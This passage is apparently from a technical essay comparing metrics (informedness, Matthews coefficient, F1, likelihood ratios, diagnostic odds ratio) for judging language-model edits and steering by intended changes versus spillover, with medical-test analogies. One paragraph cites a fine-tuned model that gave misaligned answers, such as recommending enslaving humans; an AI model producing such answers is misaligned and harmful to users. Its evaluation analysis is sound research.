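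Chanin recommends against using TPP at all. When the tester removed 50 or more features, TPP scores fell as the autoencoders trained for longer, as if training made them worse. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found in 2024 that scores rose on average during training. On artificial data with known features, TPP with ten features removed had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an autoencoder's features matched the true ones. These results don't count against subtraction itself, since the RAVEL score can also be expressed using a difference and was among the most repeatable in the same audit. But Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features, so its repeatability doesn't establish that it measures the right thing.

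### Edits with the same score

Two more invented edits, tested on the same 1,000 prompts, both have a J of 0.20. Edit C changes 20% of in-scope responses and no controls, while Edit D changes 90% of in-scope responses and 70% of controls. C therefore makes 20 intended changes and no unintended ones, while D makes 90 intended changes and 630 unintended ones. Most people who had to deploy one of these models would surely prefer one to the other.

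RAVEL contains a real pair of this kind. For attributes of verbs, such as the past tense, multi-task DAS left nearly everything unchanged, with a Cause of 8.8% and an Iso of 90.2%, while plain DAS changed about half of everything, with a Cause of 52.3% and an Iso of 51.3%. Their final scores were 49.5% and 51.8%, which correspond to J values of −0.01 and 0.04.

Because informedness subtracts one rate from the other, ten points of spillover cancel ten points of intended change whether the rates are high or low, so a high success rate can offset heavy damage. *The Signs Were Always There* notes that TPP favours whichever method changes the activations more, because it is also a difference and not a ratio. Chanin's figures for a single autoencoder fit that description, with TPP rising from 0.025 when 10 features were removed to 0.157 with 100 and 0.345 with 500.

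J also counts every changed control equally, however bad the new response is. Suppose 20 of the 900 controls were like the questions on which Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. About four answers would become misaligned, including perhaps one that recommends enslaving humans, and J would fall by 4/900, or about 0.004. Four harmless changes to answers about favourite colours would lower J by the same amount. No threshold on J will reliably catch rare and severe changes, so a tester who worries about them has to count them separately.

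Karvonen and colleagues warn in *SAEBench* against combining their eight benchmark scores into one, because doing so requires arbitrary weights that could hide important trade-offs. The warning also applies to J, because anyone who picks the edit with the highest J accepts a particular weight for spillover, whether or not it suits the purpose of the edit.

### The case for the Matthews correlation

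Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer a different summary of the same table, to informedness as well as to balanced accuracy. The Matthews coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, which for an edit are whether the prompt is in scope and whether its response changed:

MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

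Their main reason comes from an earlier paper, *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, in which Chicco and Jurman (2020) argue that the coefficient is high only if the predictions did well in all four cells of the table. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) proposed it as the standard measure for two-class classifiers.

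J and the Matthews coefficient disagree because the coefficient also depends on *markedness*, the same kind of difference as informedness but taken down the columns of the table. When informedness and markedness are both positive, the coefficient is the square root of their product, an identity given in Powers's paper. For an edit, markedness is the in-scope fraction of the changed responses minus the in-scope fraction of the unchanged ones, a/(a + c) − b/(b + d). Edit A's is 90/270 − 10/730 = 0.32 and edit B's is 60/78 − 40/922 = 0.73. Two-thirds of the changes that A made were unwanted. J does not measure this fraction, but the Matthews coefficient reflects it and reverses the ranking, with 0.47 for A and 0.65 for B. The coefficient also separates edits C and D, at 0.43 and 0.13.

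The usual reply is that the columns depend on prevalence. In the table below, each edit's two rates stay the same and only the mix of prompts varies.

| In-scope share | MCC, edit A | MCC, edit B | J, edit A | J, edit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The Matthews coefficient is higher for edit B when less than about a third of the prompts are in scope, and higher for edit A when more are. A tester could therefore make either edit score higher by changing the number of controls, even if the edited models behave the same.

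The dependence matters less when the test set has the same mix of prompts as actual use, because the coefficient then describes how the edit performs in use. A hospital may know roughly how common a disease is among its patients, but developers will seldom have as good an estimate of the share of prompts that are in scope for an edit. Part of the case for looking at the columns is also weaker for edits, because the tester already knows which prompts are in scope.

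Still, Chicco and colleagues are right that J can be high even when a large majority of the changes are unwanted. J is safer than the Matthews coefficient for comparing papers that use different proportions of controls, provided the papers report both rates beside it. As Powers points out, the two rates and the prevalence are enough to calculate every other ratio in the table. Readers who prefer the Matthews coefficient can therefore calculate it for whatever in-scope share they expect, but they cannot recover the two rates from the coefficient alone.

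## Why precision, F1 and averaged scores can mislead

Precision, F1 and accuracy, like the Matthews coefficient, combine counts from both rows of the table. They therefore depend on the in-scope share and change when the tester writes more controls. Powers calls judging systems by precision and F1 "common but poorly motivated". The three scores differ in how much they distort comparisons between edits.

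### Precision and F1

Let t be the intended change rate, s the spillover rate and p the in-scope share. The test set then has k = (1 − p)/p controls for every in-scope prompt. For edits A and B, tested on 100 in-scope prompts and 900 controls, k is 9. Per in-scope prompt, an edit makes t intended changes and ks unwanted ones, so

precision = t / (t + ks).

This gives 0.90/(0.90 + 1.80) = 0.33 for A and 0.60/(0.60 + 0.18) = 0.77 for B. With only 100 controls and the same two rates, k would be 1 and precision would rise to 0.82 for A and 0.97 for B. B has higher precision whenever both edits are tested at the same in-scope share, because it makes fewer unwanted changes for each intended one and k multiplies both edits' spillover equally. But if the edits come from different papers, with A tested on 100 controls and B on 900, A looks more precise (0.82 against 0.77).

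Precision also ignores missed changes. An edit that changed one in-scope response out of 100 and nothing else would have a precision of 1.00.

*F1* deals with that problem by combining precision with the intended change rate, which machine-learning papers call *recall*. It is the *harmonic mean* of the two, i.e. the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals, and this kind of mean stays closer to the smaller number than an ordinary average does. After some algebra,

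F1 = 2t / (t + ks + 1) = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a, b and c are the intended changes, missed changes and spillover in the two-by-two table. The version with counts is easier to interpret. It measures the overlap between the prompts that should have changed and the prompts that did, as a fraction of the average size of the two sets. Edit A should have changed 100 responses and changed 270, with an overlap of 90, so its F1 is 90/185 = 0.49. For B it is 60/89 = 0.67.

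Changing the mix of prompts can reverse which of two edits has the higher F1, but not which has the higher precision. In the table below, only the mix of prompts changes, while each edit's two rates stay the same.

| In-scope share | F1, edit A | F1, edit B | F1, change everything | Accuracy, edit A | Accuracy, edit B | Accuracy, no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
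| 10% | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

With 100 in-scope prompts, B has the higher F1 if there are more than about 294 controls, and A does if there are fewer, even though the edited models are the same in both cases. A tester who preferred A could give it the higher F1 by deleting three-quarters of the 900 controls at random.

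The "change everything" column is for an edit that changes every in-scope response as intended and every control as well. Both rates are 1, so F1 = 2/(2 + k), which simplifies to

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

Informedness, the difference between the two rates, is always zero for this edit, but its F1 rises from 0.18 when a tenth of the prompts are in scope to 0.67 when half are. With fewer than about 69 controls per 100 in-scope prompts, its F1 is higher than that of B, which left 98% of the controls unchanged. Readers therefore need to know the in-scope share to tell whether an F1 of 0.7 is good or poor.

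Powers's main objection is that F1 ignores the preserved responses, d. This is a strange omission for measuring an edit, since preserving responses is half of the job. But it does mean that adding easy controls to the test can't inflate F1, as it can J. Suppose the tester added 900 easy controls, all of which edit A left alone. A's spillover rate would halve to 0.10 and its J would rise from 0.70 to 0.80, although the edited model would be no better. F1 would stay at 0.49. F1 would fall, however, if the added controls were as difficult as the existing ones, while J would not change.

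Statisticians also call F1 the *proportion of specific agreement* for positives. Powers notes that they use it together with the matching figure for negatives, 2d/(2d + b + c), so that the pair covers the whole table. On the original 1,000 prompts, the figure for negatives is 0.88 for A and 0.97 for B, so B leads on both measures. With 100 controls, it is 0.84 for A and 0.82 for B, so A leads on both. Reporting the pair fills the gap that Powers complains of, but both figures still depend on the mix of prompts.

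### Accuracy

*Accuracy* is the share of all prompts with the right outcome, whether that is an intended change or a preserved response:

accuracy = pt + (1 − p)(1 − s).

Accuracy is an average of the intended change rate and the specificity, weighted by the numbers of in-scope prompts and controls. When few prompts are in scope, it is close to the specificity alone. In the 1,000-prompt test, edit A has an accuracy of 0.81, which is lower than the 0.90 for leaving the model unedited. With equal numbers of in-scope prompts and controls, A scores 0.85 and the unedited model scores 0.50.

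The ranking of A and B by accuracy also depends on the share of prompts that are in scope. B has the higher accuracy when that share is below 37.5%, the higher Matthews coefficient when it is below about a third, and the higher F1 when it is below about 25%. With 30% in scope, B would rank first on accuracy and the Matthews coefficient but second on F1, even though all three scores use the same judgments of the same responses.

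F1 and accuracy also err in opposite directions. An edit that changes nothing gets an F1 of zero, however many controls it preserves, but its accuracy is close to 1 if nearly all prompts are controls. An edit that changes everything gets an accuracy of only p, the share of prompts that are targets, but its F1 is nearly 2p when p is small.

As with the Matthews coefficient, the dependence matters less if the test has the same mix of prompts as actual use.

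### The harmonic mean of three editing scores

Papers on knowledge editing often report a single score that avoids this problem. Since the 2022 paper that introduced ROME, this has usually been the harmonic mean of efficacy, the paraphrase score (called generalization above) and the neighbourhood score, which measures specificity on related subjects. Each of the three is a proportion within its own group of prompts, so adding more controls of the same kind does not change the score.

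Suppose that edits A and B do equally well on original questions and paraphrases. Their harmonic means are then

A: 3 / (1/0.90 + 1/0.90 + 1/0.80) = 0.86

B: 3 / (1/0.60 + 1/0.60 + 1/0.98) = 0.69

for any number of controls. The harmonic mean also deals sensibly with the two extreme edits. Changing everything and changing nothing both score zero, because one of the three components is zero. An ordinary average would not do this. It would equal the accuracy on a test with two-thirds of the prompts in scope, and changing everything would score 0.67.

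But the harmonic mean has a fixed weighting of its own. Two of its three components measure success on the target, and the lowest component has the most influence. Edit C (cautious) and edit D (sweeping) both have a J of 0.20, but their harmonic means are 0.27 and 0.54. D scores twice as high even though it disturbs 630 controls, because C's intended change rate (0.20) is lower than D's specificity (0.30). With 900 controls, F1 reverses the ranking, with 0.33 for C and 0.22 for D.

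High scores on the target can also offset low specificity in an averaged score. *MetaKE* reports CounterFact scores for AlphaEdit on LLaMA3 of 99.23% for efficacy, 86.21% for generalization and 77.16% for specificity, which have a harmonic mean of 86.6%. A method with perfect efficacy and generalization would reach the same mean with a specificity of only 68.3%. The combined score does not show this nine-point difference in specificity, which someone choosing between the two methods would probably want to know about.

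Among very good edits, the harmonic mean changes little with the amount of spillover. If efficacy and generalization are both 95%, improving specificity from 98% to 99.9% raises the score only from 0.960 to 0.966, even though the edit now disturbs 1 control in 1,000 instead of 20. Informedness has the same weakness, rising only from 0.930 to 0.949.

### Steering F1

The clearest published case of an F1 score and informedness ranking real interventions in opposite orders comes from AntiPaSTO, Clark's honesty-steering method. Clark designed a new metric, *Steering F1*, to reward targeted steering. It is meant to add credit when an answer flips towards honesty, and to subtract credit when an answer flips towards dishonesty or when steering changes answers about arithmetic or favourite colours, which honesty steering should not affect.

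Steering F1 uses n, the number of net correct flips (correct minus wrong, with a minimum of zero). Clark subtracts the wrong flips because the standard F1 would treat correct and wrong flips as independent. Precision is n/(n + control flips), and recall is n divided by the number of honesty questions. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, multiplied by 100 and by a factor that depends on probability mass.

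Clark weights each flip by how confident the model was before steering, |y₀|/σ, where y₀ is the original log-odds of "Yes" and σ is the spread of the log-odds within that group of questions. In the same group, flipping an answer that the model gave with 98% probability (log-odds of 4) counts 20 times as much as flipping one it gave with 55% probability (log-odds of 0.2). The weighting is meant to make scores comparable between models, and it also addresses the objection that answers near the dividing line flip too easily. But the weighted score is no longer a share of answers, and users of the model will encounter the flips unweighted.

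The probability factor is harder to interpret because its reported values don't seem to match its definition. Clark defines it through the total probability that steering moves, as a penalty for weak effects, but a baseline that flipped no answers on Gemma-3-1B has a probability mass of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for AntiPaSTO. The reported figure is more likely the probability that the steered model still gives to the two permitted answers, in which case the factor penalises incoherent output. For most of the results, it is close to 1 and makes little difference.

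These are the paper's results for Gemma-3-1B, with J added. Prompting means telling the model to be honest or dishonest. Arithmetic steering adds a direction calculated from the model's activations without training.

| | Steering F1 | Correct flips | Wrong flips | Control flips | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% | −0.17 |
| Prompting | 4.5 | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% | −0.03 |
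| Arithmetic steering | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |

AntiPaSTO's Steering F1 is 6.9 times that of prompting, the figure Clark gives in the abstract, and arithmetic steering fails completely on this measure. Informedness ranks the three methods in the opposite order. Arithmetic steering comes first because it had no effect, while the other two changed a larger share of the controls than of the honesty questions.

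Clark defines the second column as all honesty answers that changed, which would include the wrong flips. That definition can't hold for every row of the full table, because prompting on the smaller Gemma-3-270M has 0.3% in this column but 3.9% wrong flips. The column must count only correct flips, so J for AntiPaSTO on Gemma-3-1B is −0.17. The −0.19 calculated earlier from the definition is the value of J if each wrong flip also cancels a correct one.

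AntiPaSTO has a negative J because it disturbed unrelated answers more often than it moved answers towards honesty. Still, about 94% of the honesty answers it flipped went the right way (29.9 out of 31.8), which would be very unlikely if it had flipped them at random.

### Why the two scores disagree

The published scores fit a formula that uses percentages better than one that uses counts, so the in-scope share may not affect them as it did in the examples of A and B. The formula's wording suggests counts, since it divides by the number of target samples. If it did use counts, honesty questions would dominate the score, because Clark wrote 40 controls and had many more dilemmas.

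Gemma-3-12B provides a good check, because its probability factor is 1.00. After weighting by confidence, AntiPaSTO flipped 54.5% of the honesty answers correctly and 7.6% wrongly, for a net 46.9%, and it flipped 67.9% of the controls. With percentages, the formula gives

2 × 0.469 / (0.469 + 0.679 + 1) = 0.437,

or 43.7, and the published score is 43.9. With counts, 40 controls and the 145 items in which honesty conflicts with another value, the result would be about 57, and a larger set of honesty questions would push it higher still. Prompting on Qwen3-4B gives a similar answer, with 2.5 from percentages and 2.6 in the table. The results for Qwen3-14B don't fit (AntiPaSTO comes to 14 instead of 25.7), so the matter isn't settled, but Clark probably used percentages.

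Using percentages is equivalent to setting k = 1 in the formula for F1, as if there were equal numbers of honesty questions and controls. Powers mentions this as a way to make such measures independent of prevalence. The number of controls then no longer affects F1, so the reversal must have another cause.

Part of AntiPaSTO's advantage over prompting on Gemma-3-1B comes from the confidence weighting. Without the weights or the probability factor, AntiPaSTO would score about 32 and prompting about 14, so the advantage would shrink from a factor of 6.9 to about 2.2. The weighting lowers prompting's score most because prompting mainly flipped answers that the model was unsure about. It reduces prompting's share of correct flips from 10.0% to 2.9%, but AntiPaSTO's only from 29.9% to 26.9%.

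The rest comes from F1 itself. In the unweighted version, precision is almost the same for the two methods, at 37% for AntiPaSTO and 39% for prompting. Each made roughly three unwanted flips for every two net correct ones. AntiPaSTO simply made more of both, and F1 rewards that. If an edit makes r unwanted changes for each intended one, and the two groups of prompts have equal weight, then

F1 = 2 / (1/t + 1 + r).

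For a fixed r, F1 increases with t. Strengthening an edit therefore raises its F1 if spillover grows only in proportion, even when the edit changes controls more often than in-scope prompts. In that case r is greater than 1, so J, which equals t(1 − r), falls as t increases.

The unweighted score also penalizes flipped controls less than J does. AntiPaSTO flipped nearly half of the controls on Gemma-3-1B and scored 32, when it would have scored 44 with no controls flipped. The same flips lowered J by 47 percentage points, which is more than the entire intended effect.

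The choice between these penalties depends on what the edit is for. Clark wants a tool for investigating what a model does when steered towards or away from honesty, and a researcher might tolerate some changed answers about colours in return for a strong effect. For a model that people will use, flipping 47% of answers to unrelated questions seems very hard to accept. Readers can't learn of those flips from the score of 31.2 in either case. Clark does print the raw flip rates beside the score so that readers need not rely on a custom metric, and this comparison would have been impossible without them.

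### Other models and another set of figures

Steering F1 and J sometimes agree. On Gemma-3-270M, AntiPaSTO correctly flipped 42.9% of honesty answers, wrongly flipped 4.6%, and flipped 19.9% of the controls. Its Steering F1 is 38.7 and its J is +0.23, compared with zero and −0.18 for prompting. AntiPaSTO is better than prompting or no edit on both scores.

However, AntiPaSTO has a negative J on the other 14 of the 15 models in Clark's full table, which counts training stages of the OLMo family as separate models. The highest Steering F1 in the table, 43.9, is for Gemma-3-12B. On that model, AntiPaSTO changed about half of the honesty answers as intended but also changed two-thirds of the controls, giving a J of −0.17.

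Results on the same model show why Clark wanted to subtract wrong flips. Prompting has a slightly positive J (33.9% − 30.6% = +0.03), but it also flipped 27.8% of the honesty answers the wrong way. J counts those only as missed changes. Subtracting the wrong flips lowers prompting's score to −0.25, level with AntiPaSTO. Testers who report J for a value edit should therefore also report wrong-direction changes.

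Prompting on OLMo3-Think flipped 1.3% of honesty answers correctly and 8.9% wrongly, and it also flipped 21.5% of the controls. Because Clark sets negative net results to zero, it scored 0.0, the same as arithmetic steering on Gemma-3-1B, which changed nothing.

All of these conclusions depend on the control flips, which are in some doubt for Gemma-3-1B. A shorter account of the same experiment reports the same Steering F1 scores and the same flips on honesty questions, but control flips of 2.1% for AntiPaSTO and 8.2% for prompting, instead of 47.0% and 13.4%. The smaller figures may be confidence-weighted, which would reconcile the two accounts, but this is a guess. Without the probability factor, the Steering F1 formula gives AntiPaSTO about 40 with the low figure and 29 with the high one. The published score of 31.2 is an average over random seeds with a standard deviation of 5.3, so both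 results are too close to it to rule out either figure. AntiPaSTO's J would be +0.28 with the low figure and −0.17 with the high one.

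## Likelihood ratios and the diagnostic odds ratio

The doubt about those control flips matters far more when the two rates are divided than when one is subtracted from the other. With the low figure, AntiPaSTO was 14 times as likely to flip an honesty answer correctly as to flip a control answer (29.9% against 2.1%). With the high figure, it was only 0.64 times as likely. This quotient is the *positive likelihood ratio*, or LR+. Dividing the share of missed changes by the share of preserved responses gives the *negative likelihood ratio*, or LR−:

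LR+ = intended change rate / spillover rate

LR− = (1 − intended change rate) / specificity

Edit A has an LR+ of 0.90/0.20 = 4.5 and an LR− of 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. Edit B has an LR+ of 0.60/0.02 = 30 and an LR− of 0.40/0.98 = 0.41. A good edit has a high LR+ and a low LR−. Both ratios equal 1 if an edit changes the same share of each group. No published evaluation of model edits appears to report either ratio.

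### Odds before and after a test

Doctors use likelihood ratios to update the odds that a patient has a disease. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, give the example of smoking history as a test for obstructive airway disease. Of 148 patients with the disease, 42 had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 40 years. Only 2 of 144 patients without the disease had done so, which gives a ratio of 20.4. The rule for using it is Bayes' theorem, written in odds:

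odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

If a patient's symptoms suggest a 10% probability of disease, the odds are 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. A history of heavy smoking, with a likelihood ratio of 20.4, raises the odds to 0.11 × 20.4 = 2.27, or a probability of 69%. The ratio comes from the study and the starting odds from the patient, so a doctor can use the same ratio, unlike precision, in a clinic where the disease is rarer.

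Deeks and Altman repeat a rule of thumb that a likelihood ratio above 10 or below 0.1 is strong evidence in most circumstances. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* gives published values of 13 to 33 for a positive mammogram and 2.6 for a chest X-ray that indicates pneumonia. Its survey suggests that doctors should do the calculation rather than trust intuition, because their estimates for a positive exercise stress test implied a ratio of 21, while the evidence supports 2.0 to 2.7.

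### What a changed response indicates

User prompts, unlike test prompts, have no labels. Suppose a developer runs a log of real prompts through the original and edited models, and a reviewer reads the responses that differ. The likelihood ratios then give the probability that a prompt was in scope, given whether its response changed.

If 10% of the prompts are in scope, the starting odds are 1/9. A changed response raises them to 4.5/9 = 0.5 for edit A and 30/9 = 3.3 for edit B. If only 1% are in scope, the starting odds are 1/99 and the results are 0.045 and 0.30. As probabilities, these are:

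| In-scope share | A, changed | B, changed | A, unchanged | B, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 77% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 23% | 0.13% | 0.41% |

The columns for changed responses show precision, recalculated for a mix of prompts that the tester never used. In a log of 10,000 prompts with 1% in scope, edit A would change 2,070 responses, 90 of them as intended, and edit B would change 258, 60 of them as intended. B's likelihood ratio of 30 counts as strong evidence by the rule of thumb, but more than three-quarters of its changes would be unwanted because in-scope prompts are rare.

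The negative likelihood ratio matters to a reviewer who is looking for missed changes. An unchanged response reduces the odds that the prompt was in scope to an eighth of their previous value with edit A, and to about two-fifths with edit B. In the same log, about one unchanged response in 793 would be a missed change with A, compared with one in 244 with B.

One result of a test can be informative even when the other is nearly useless. The prostate test in the study of 2,162 men has an LR+ of only 1.16, but its LR− is 0.13, about the same as edit A's. A negative result lowered the probability of cancer from 23% to under 4%, a drop that is not apparent from the test's J of 0.14.

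All these updates assume that the edit changes the model's answers to users' prompts at the same rates as its answers to the test prompts. A tester who chose unusually difficult controls would underestimate LR+ in ordinary use.

### Separate ratios for small and large changes

Deeks and Altman point out that every possible test result has its own likelihood ratio, so researchers don't need to reduce the results to positive and negative. In the smoking study, a history of 20 to 40 pack-years (packs per day times years) had a ratio of 1.01, so it was almost no evidence either way.

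The same applies to the size of a change in a model's response. Suppose the tester splits edit A's changes into large and small ones:

| Change in response | In-scope prompts | Control prompts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 40 | 18 |
| Small | 10 | 140 | 0.64 |
| None | 10 | 720 | 0.125 |

In this example, a small change is weak evidence that the prompt was a control, although the overall LR+ is 4.5. The reviewer should read the large changes first. Wrong-direction changes can also have their own row, which is better than counting them as missed changes because a reviewer comparing the two models' responses will see them as changes.

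### Why informedness and the positive ratio disagree

Informedness subtracts the spillover rate from the intended change rate, whereas LR+ divides by it. If edit B's spillover rate fell from 0.02 to 0.01, its LR+ would double from 30 to 60, but its J would rise only from 0.58 to 0.59. With t for the intended change rate, the two are related by

J = t × (1 − 1/LR+).

J is therefore the intended change rate reduced by a fraction that accounts for spillover. The reduction is a thirtieth of the rate for edit B and more than a fifth for edit A. A still has the higher J because its intended change rate is 0.90, compared with 0.60 for B. When LR+ is very high, J is almost the same as the intended change rate.

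Forecasts of crop disease provide a real pair much like A and B. Hughes, Reed and McRoberts (2020), in *Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts*, compare two rules for predicting whether a crop will need treatment:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive rule | 0.833 | 0.844 | 0.68 | 5.3 | 0.20 |
| Cautious rule | 0.390 | 0.990 | 0.38 | 39 | 0.62 |

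If 5% of crops need treatment, a positive forecast raises the probability to 22% under the sensitive rule and 67% under the cautious one. A negative forecast lowers it to 1.0% and 3.1% respectively. A grower who wants to avoid needless spraying would probably choose the cautious rule, even though its J is much lower.

### The ratios as slopes

The difference is easier to see on a plot with the spillover rate on the horizontal axis and the intended change rate on the vertical axis. Edit A is at (0.20, 0.90) and edit B is at (0.02, 0.60). A perfect edit is in the top left corner, an edit that does nothing is at the origin, and an edit that makes the intended change in every case, including the controls, is in the top right corner.

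LR+ is the slope of the line from the origin to the edit's point, and LR− is the slope of the line from that point to the top right corner. Biggerstaff (2000), in *Comparing diagnostic tests*, used a graph of this kind to compare medical tests. Extended across the plot, the two lines through edit A divide it into four regions, which the documentation for *LRgraph*, a function that draws the graph in the programming language R, labels in medical terms. For edits they mean:

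| Position of another edit | Compared with edit A |
|---|---|
| Above both lines | Better on both ratios |
| Above the line from the origin, below the line to the corner | Better LR+, worse LR− |
| Below the line from the origin, above the line to the corner | Worse LR+, better LR− |
| Below both lines | Worse on both ratios |

Edit B has a better LR+ than edit A but a worse LR−. An edit at (0.05, 0.89) would be above both lines, with an LR+ of 17.8 and an LR− of 0.116, even though its intended change rate is slightly lower than A's. Biggerstaff makes the same point about medical tests, where one test can have better predictive values than another despite a lower sensitivity or specificity.

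J is the vertical distance from an edit's point to the diagonal that joins the origin to the top right corner. As Powers notes, points with the same J lie on a line parallel to that diagonal. Edits C and D, which both have a J of 0.20, are far apart on such a line, at (0, 0.20) and (0.70, 0.90). The line from the origin to C is vertical, so C's LR+ is infinite, while D's is 1.3. D has the better LR−, at 0.33 compared with C's 0.80.

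When the strength of an edit is adjustable, its points form a curve. LR+ at a given point describes all the changes made so far, whereas the slope of the curve there describes the extra changes from making the edit slightly stronger. The two are easy to confuse, and Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, identify this mistake in several medical papers. In their example, a blood sugar test with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95 has an LR+ of 12, but the slope of the curve at that point is only 2.7.

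### The diagnostic odds ratio

The *diagnostic odds ratio*, or DOR, combines the two likelihood ratios into one number:

DOR = LR+ / LR− = ad / (bc),

where a, b, c and d are the counts in the two-by-two table. It compares the odds of a change in the two groups. With edit A, these are 90 to 10 for in-scope prompts and 180 to 720 for controls, or 9 and 0.25, so the DOR is 36. Edit B's is 73.5. A value of 1 means that changes are no more common in one group than the other, and there is no upper limit.

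Glas, Lijmer and colleagues (2003), in *The diagnostic odds ratio*, recommend the ratio as a single indicator for comparing tests when the balance between the two kinds of error is not immediately important. Like J, it does not depend on prevalence, and it is convenient for combining results from several studies.

The DOR is higher for the more cautious option in the comparison of A and B, but this is not always the case. Glas and colleagues compare two types of scan for detecting ovarian cancer that has spread to the lining of the abdomen. Ultrasound had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 93%, while magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. Ultrasound had about twice the LR+ (10 against 4.8), but MRI had the higher DOR (77 against 31) because few of its negative results were wrong.

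Merging the two likelihood ratios into the DOR hides which kind of error an edit makes. Suppose another edit changes 98 of the 100 in-scope responses as intended but disturbs 360 of the 900 controls. Its DOR is 73.5, the same as edit B's, although B disturbs only 18 controls. The LR+ is 2.45 for this edit and 30 for B. Glas and colleagues acknowledge that the DOR cannot be used to weigh the two error rates separately and that tests with the same DOR can have very different clinical consequences. This seems a serious drawback for most edits, because a missed change and a disturbed control do different kinds of harm.

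An odds ratio can also seem high even when a test classifies poorly. *Limitations of the odds ratio* (2004) calls a marker with an odds ratio of 3 a very poor tool for classification, because it detects only 25% of cases at a false positive rate of 10%. Of AntiPaSTO's 15 results, only the one on Gemma-3-270M has a positive J, and its DOR is about 3.0.

### No observed spillover and very weak edits

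If a test finds no spillover, LR+ is infinite even if the edit made few of the intended changes. Edit C, which changed 20 of 100 in-scope responses and no controls, has a higher LR+ than edits A and B. One disturbed control among the 900 would reduce its LR+ to 180, and two would reduce it to 90, so a very high LR+ needs a confidence interval.

A common correction to the DOR, described by Glas and colleagues, adds 0.5 to every count in the table. This gives edit C a DOR of 459. With only 90 controls, again all preserved, it would be 46. The corrected DOR is finite, but it mostly reflects how many controls the tester wrote.

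An edit that changes almost nothing can also have a high LR+. Suppose an edit changes 1% of in-scope responses as intended and 0.01% of controls. Its LR+ is 0.01/0.0001 = 100, more than three times edit B's. Its DOR is 101, also higher than B's. The problem is visible only in J, which is 0.0099, and in LR−, which is 0.99, meaning that an unchanged response is almost no evidence about scope. Reports of an edit's LR+ should therefore include its LR− or intended change rate.

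### Related scores for model edits

Readers can sometimes calculate the ratios from published results. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports the accuracy of its edits as "reliability" and the share of out-of-scope outputs that match the original model's as "locality". LR+ is then reliability divided by one minus locality. This formula does not apply to papers that define locality as agreement with an answer key.

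*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses a method similar to the two-by-two table, but it alters the prompts rather than the model. It measures how often responses change when they should and when they should not, then summarises the two rates as the area under a curve. The best model depended on how many false positives the user would allow, so the area alone was not enough to choose one.

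In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of steering with a difference. They steer a model towards one value at a time, such as social justice, when it answers questions about climate change. A judge model decides whether the steered or the original response emphasises each value more. The *net steering effect* is the share of comparisons the steered response wins on the target value minus its average share on the other values. Correcting for overlap between the steering directions raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points, mostly by lowering the average share on the other values from 49.4% to 42.9%.

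LR+ requires rates that are zero when nothing changes, but steering with no effect would win about 50% of comparisons on every value, so a ratio of these scores would be misleading. Pan and colleagues do give a reason to look at ratios, however. They argue that stronger steering increases the target effect and the leakage in proportion, because the overlap between the directions fixes their ratio. If the intended change and spillover rates behaved that way, a tester could double an edit's J by doubling both rates, for example from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.20, while LR+ stayed at 3.

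The closest published relative of LR+ is a ratio with side effects in the numerator, so lower is better. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) steers with single features from sparse autoencoders and counts how many other features move by more than a threshold. It divides this count by the size of the effect on the model's output scores, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The score is not an inverse LR+, because the denominator includes both wanted and unwanted effects on the output. Like LR+, it can make tiny edits look good, because steering too weak to move any other feature past the threshold gets a perfect score of zero. When Duan compares features predicted to steer cleanly with features predicted to steer messily, the two groups have similar predicted effect sizes, which makes it harder for a feature to look clean by doing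 very little.

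## How the choice of control prompts changes measured specificity

Informedness and the likelihood ratios all use the spillover rate, which depends on the control prompts the tester chose. Similarly, the sensitivity and specificity of a medical test can vary because the test can work better in some kinds of patients than in others. Neither formula contains prevalence, and textbooks often treat both measures as fixed properties of a test. Monaghan and colleagues, for example, call them "inherently stable measures of test performance for all intents and purposes" and mention only in passing that they can vary in practice.

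### Spectrum effects in medicine

Comparing severely ill patients with healthy volunteers can make a diagnostic test look better than it is, because the study leaves out mild cases, which the test may miss, and people with other illnesses, who may test positive by mistake. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 that a test can get falsely high scores unless the study includes a broad enough range of people with and without the disease. One of their examples was the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein linked to some cancers. Doctors were optimistic about the test at first but later found it disappointing. Researchers now call differences in a test's performance between groups of patients *spectrum effects*.

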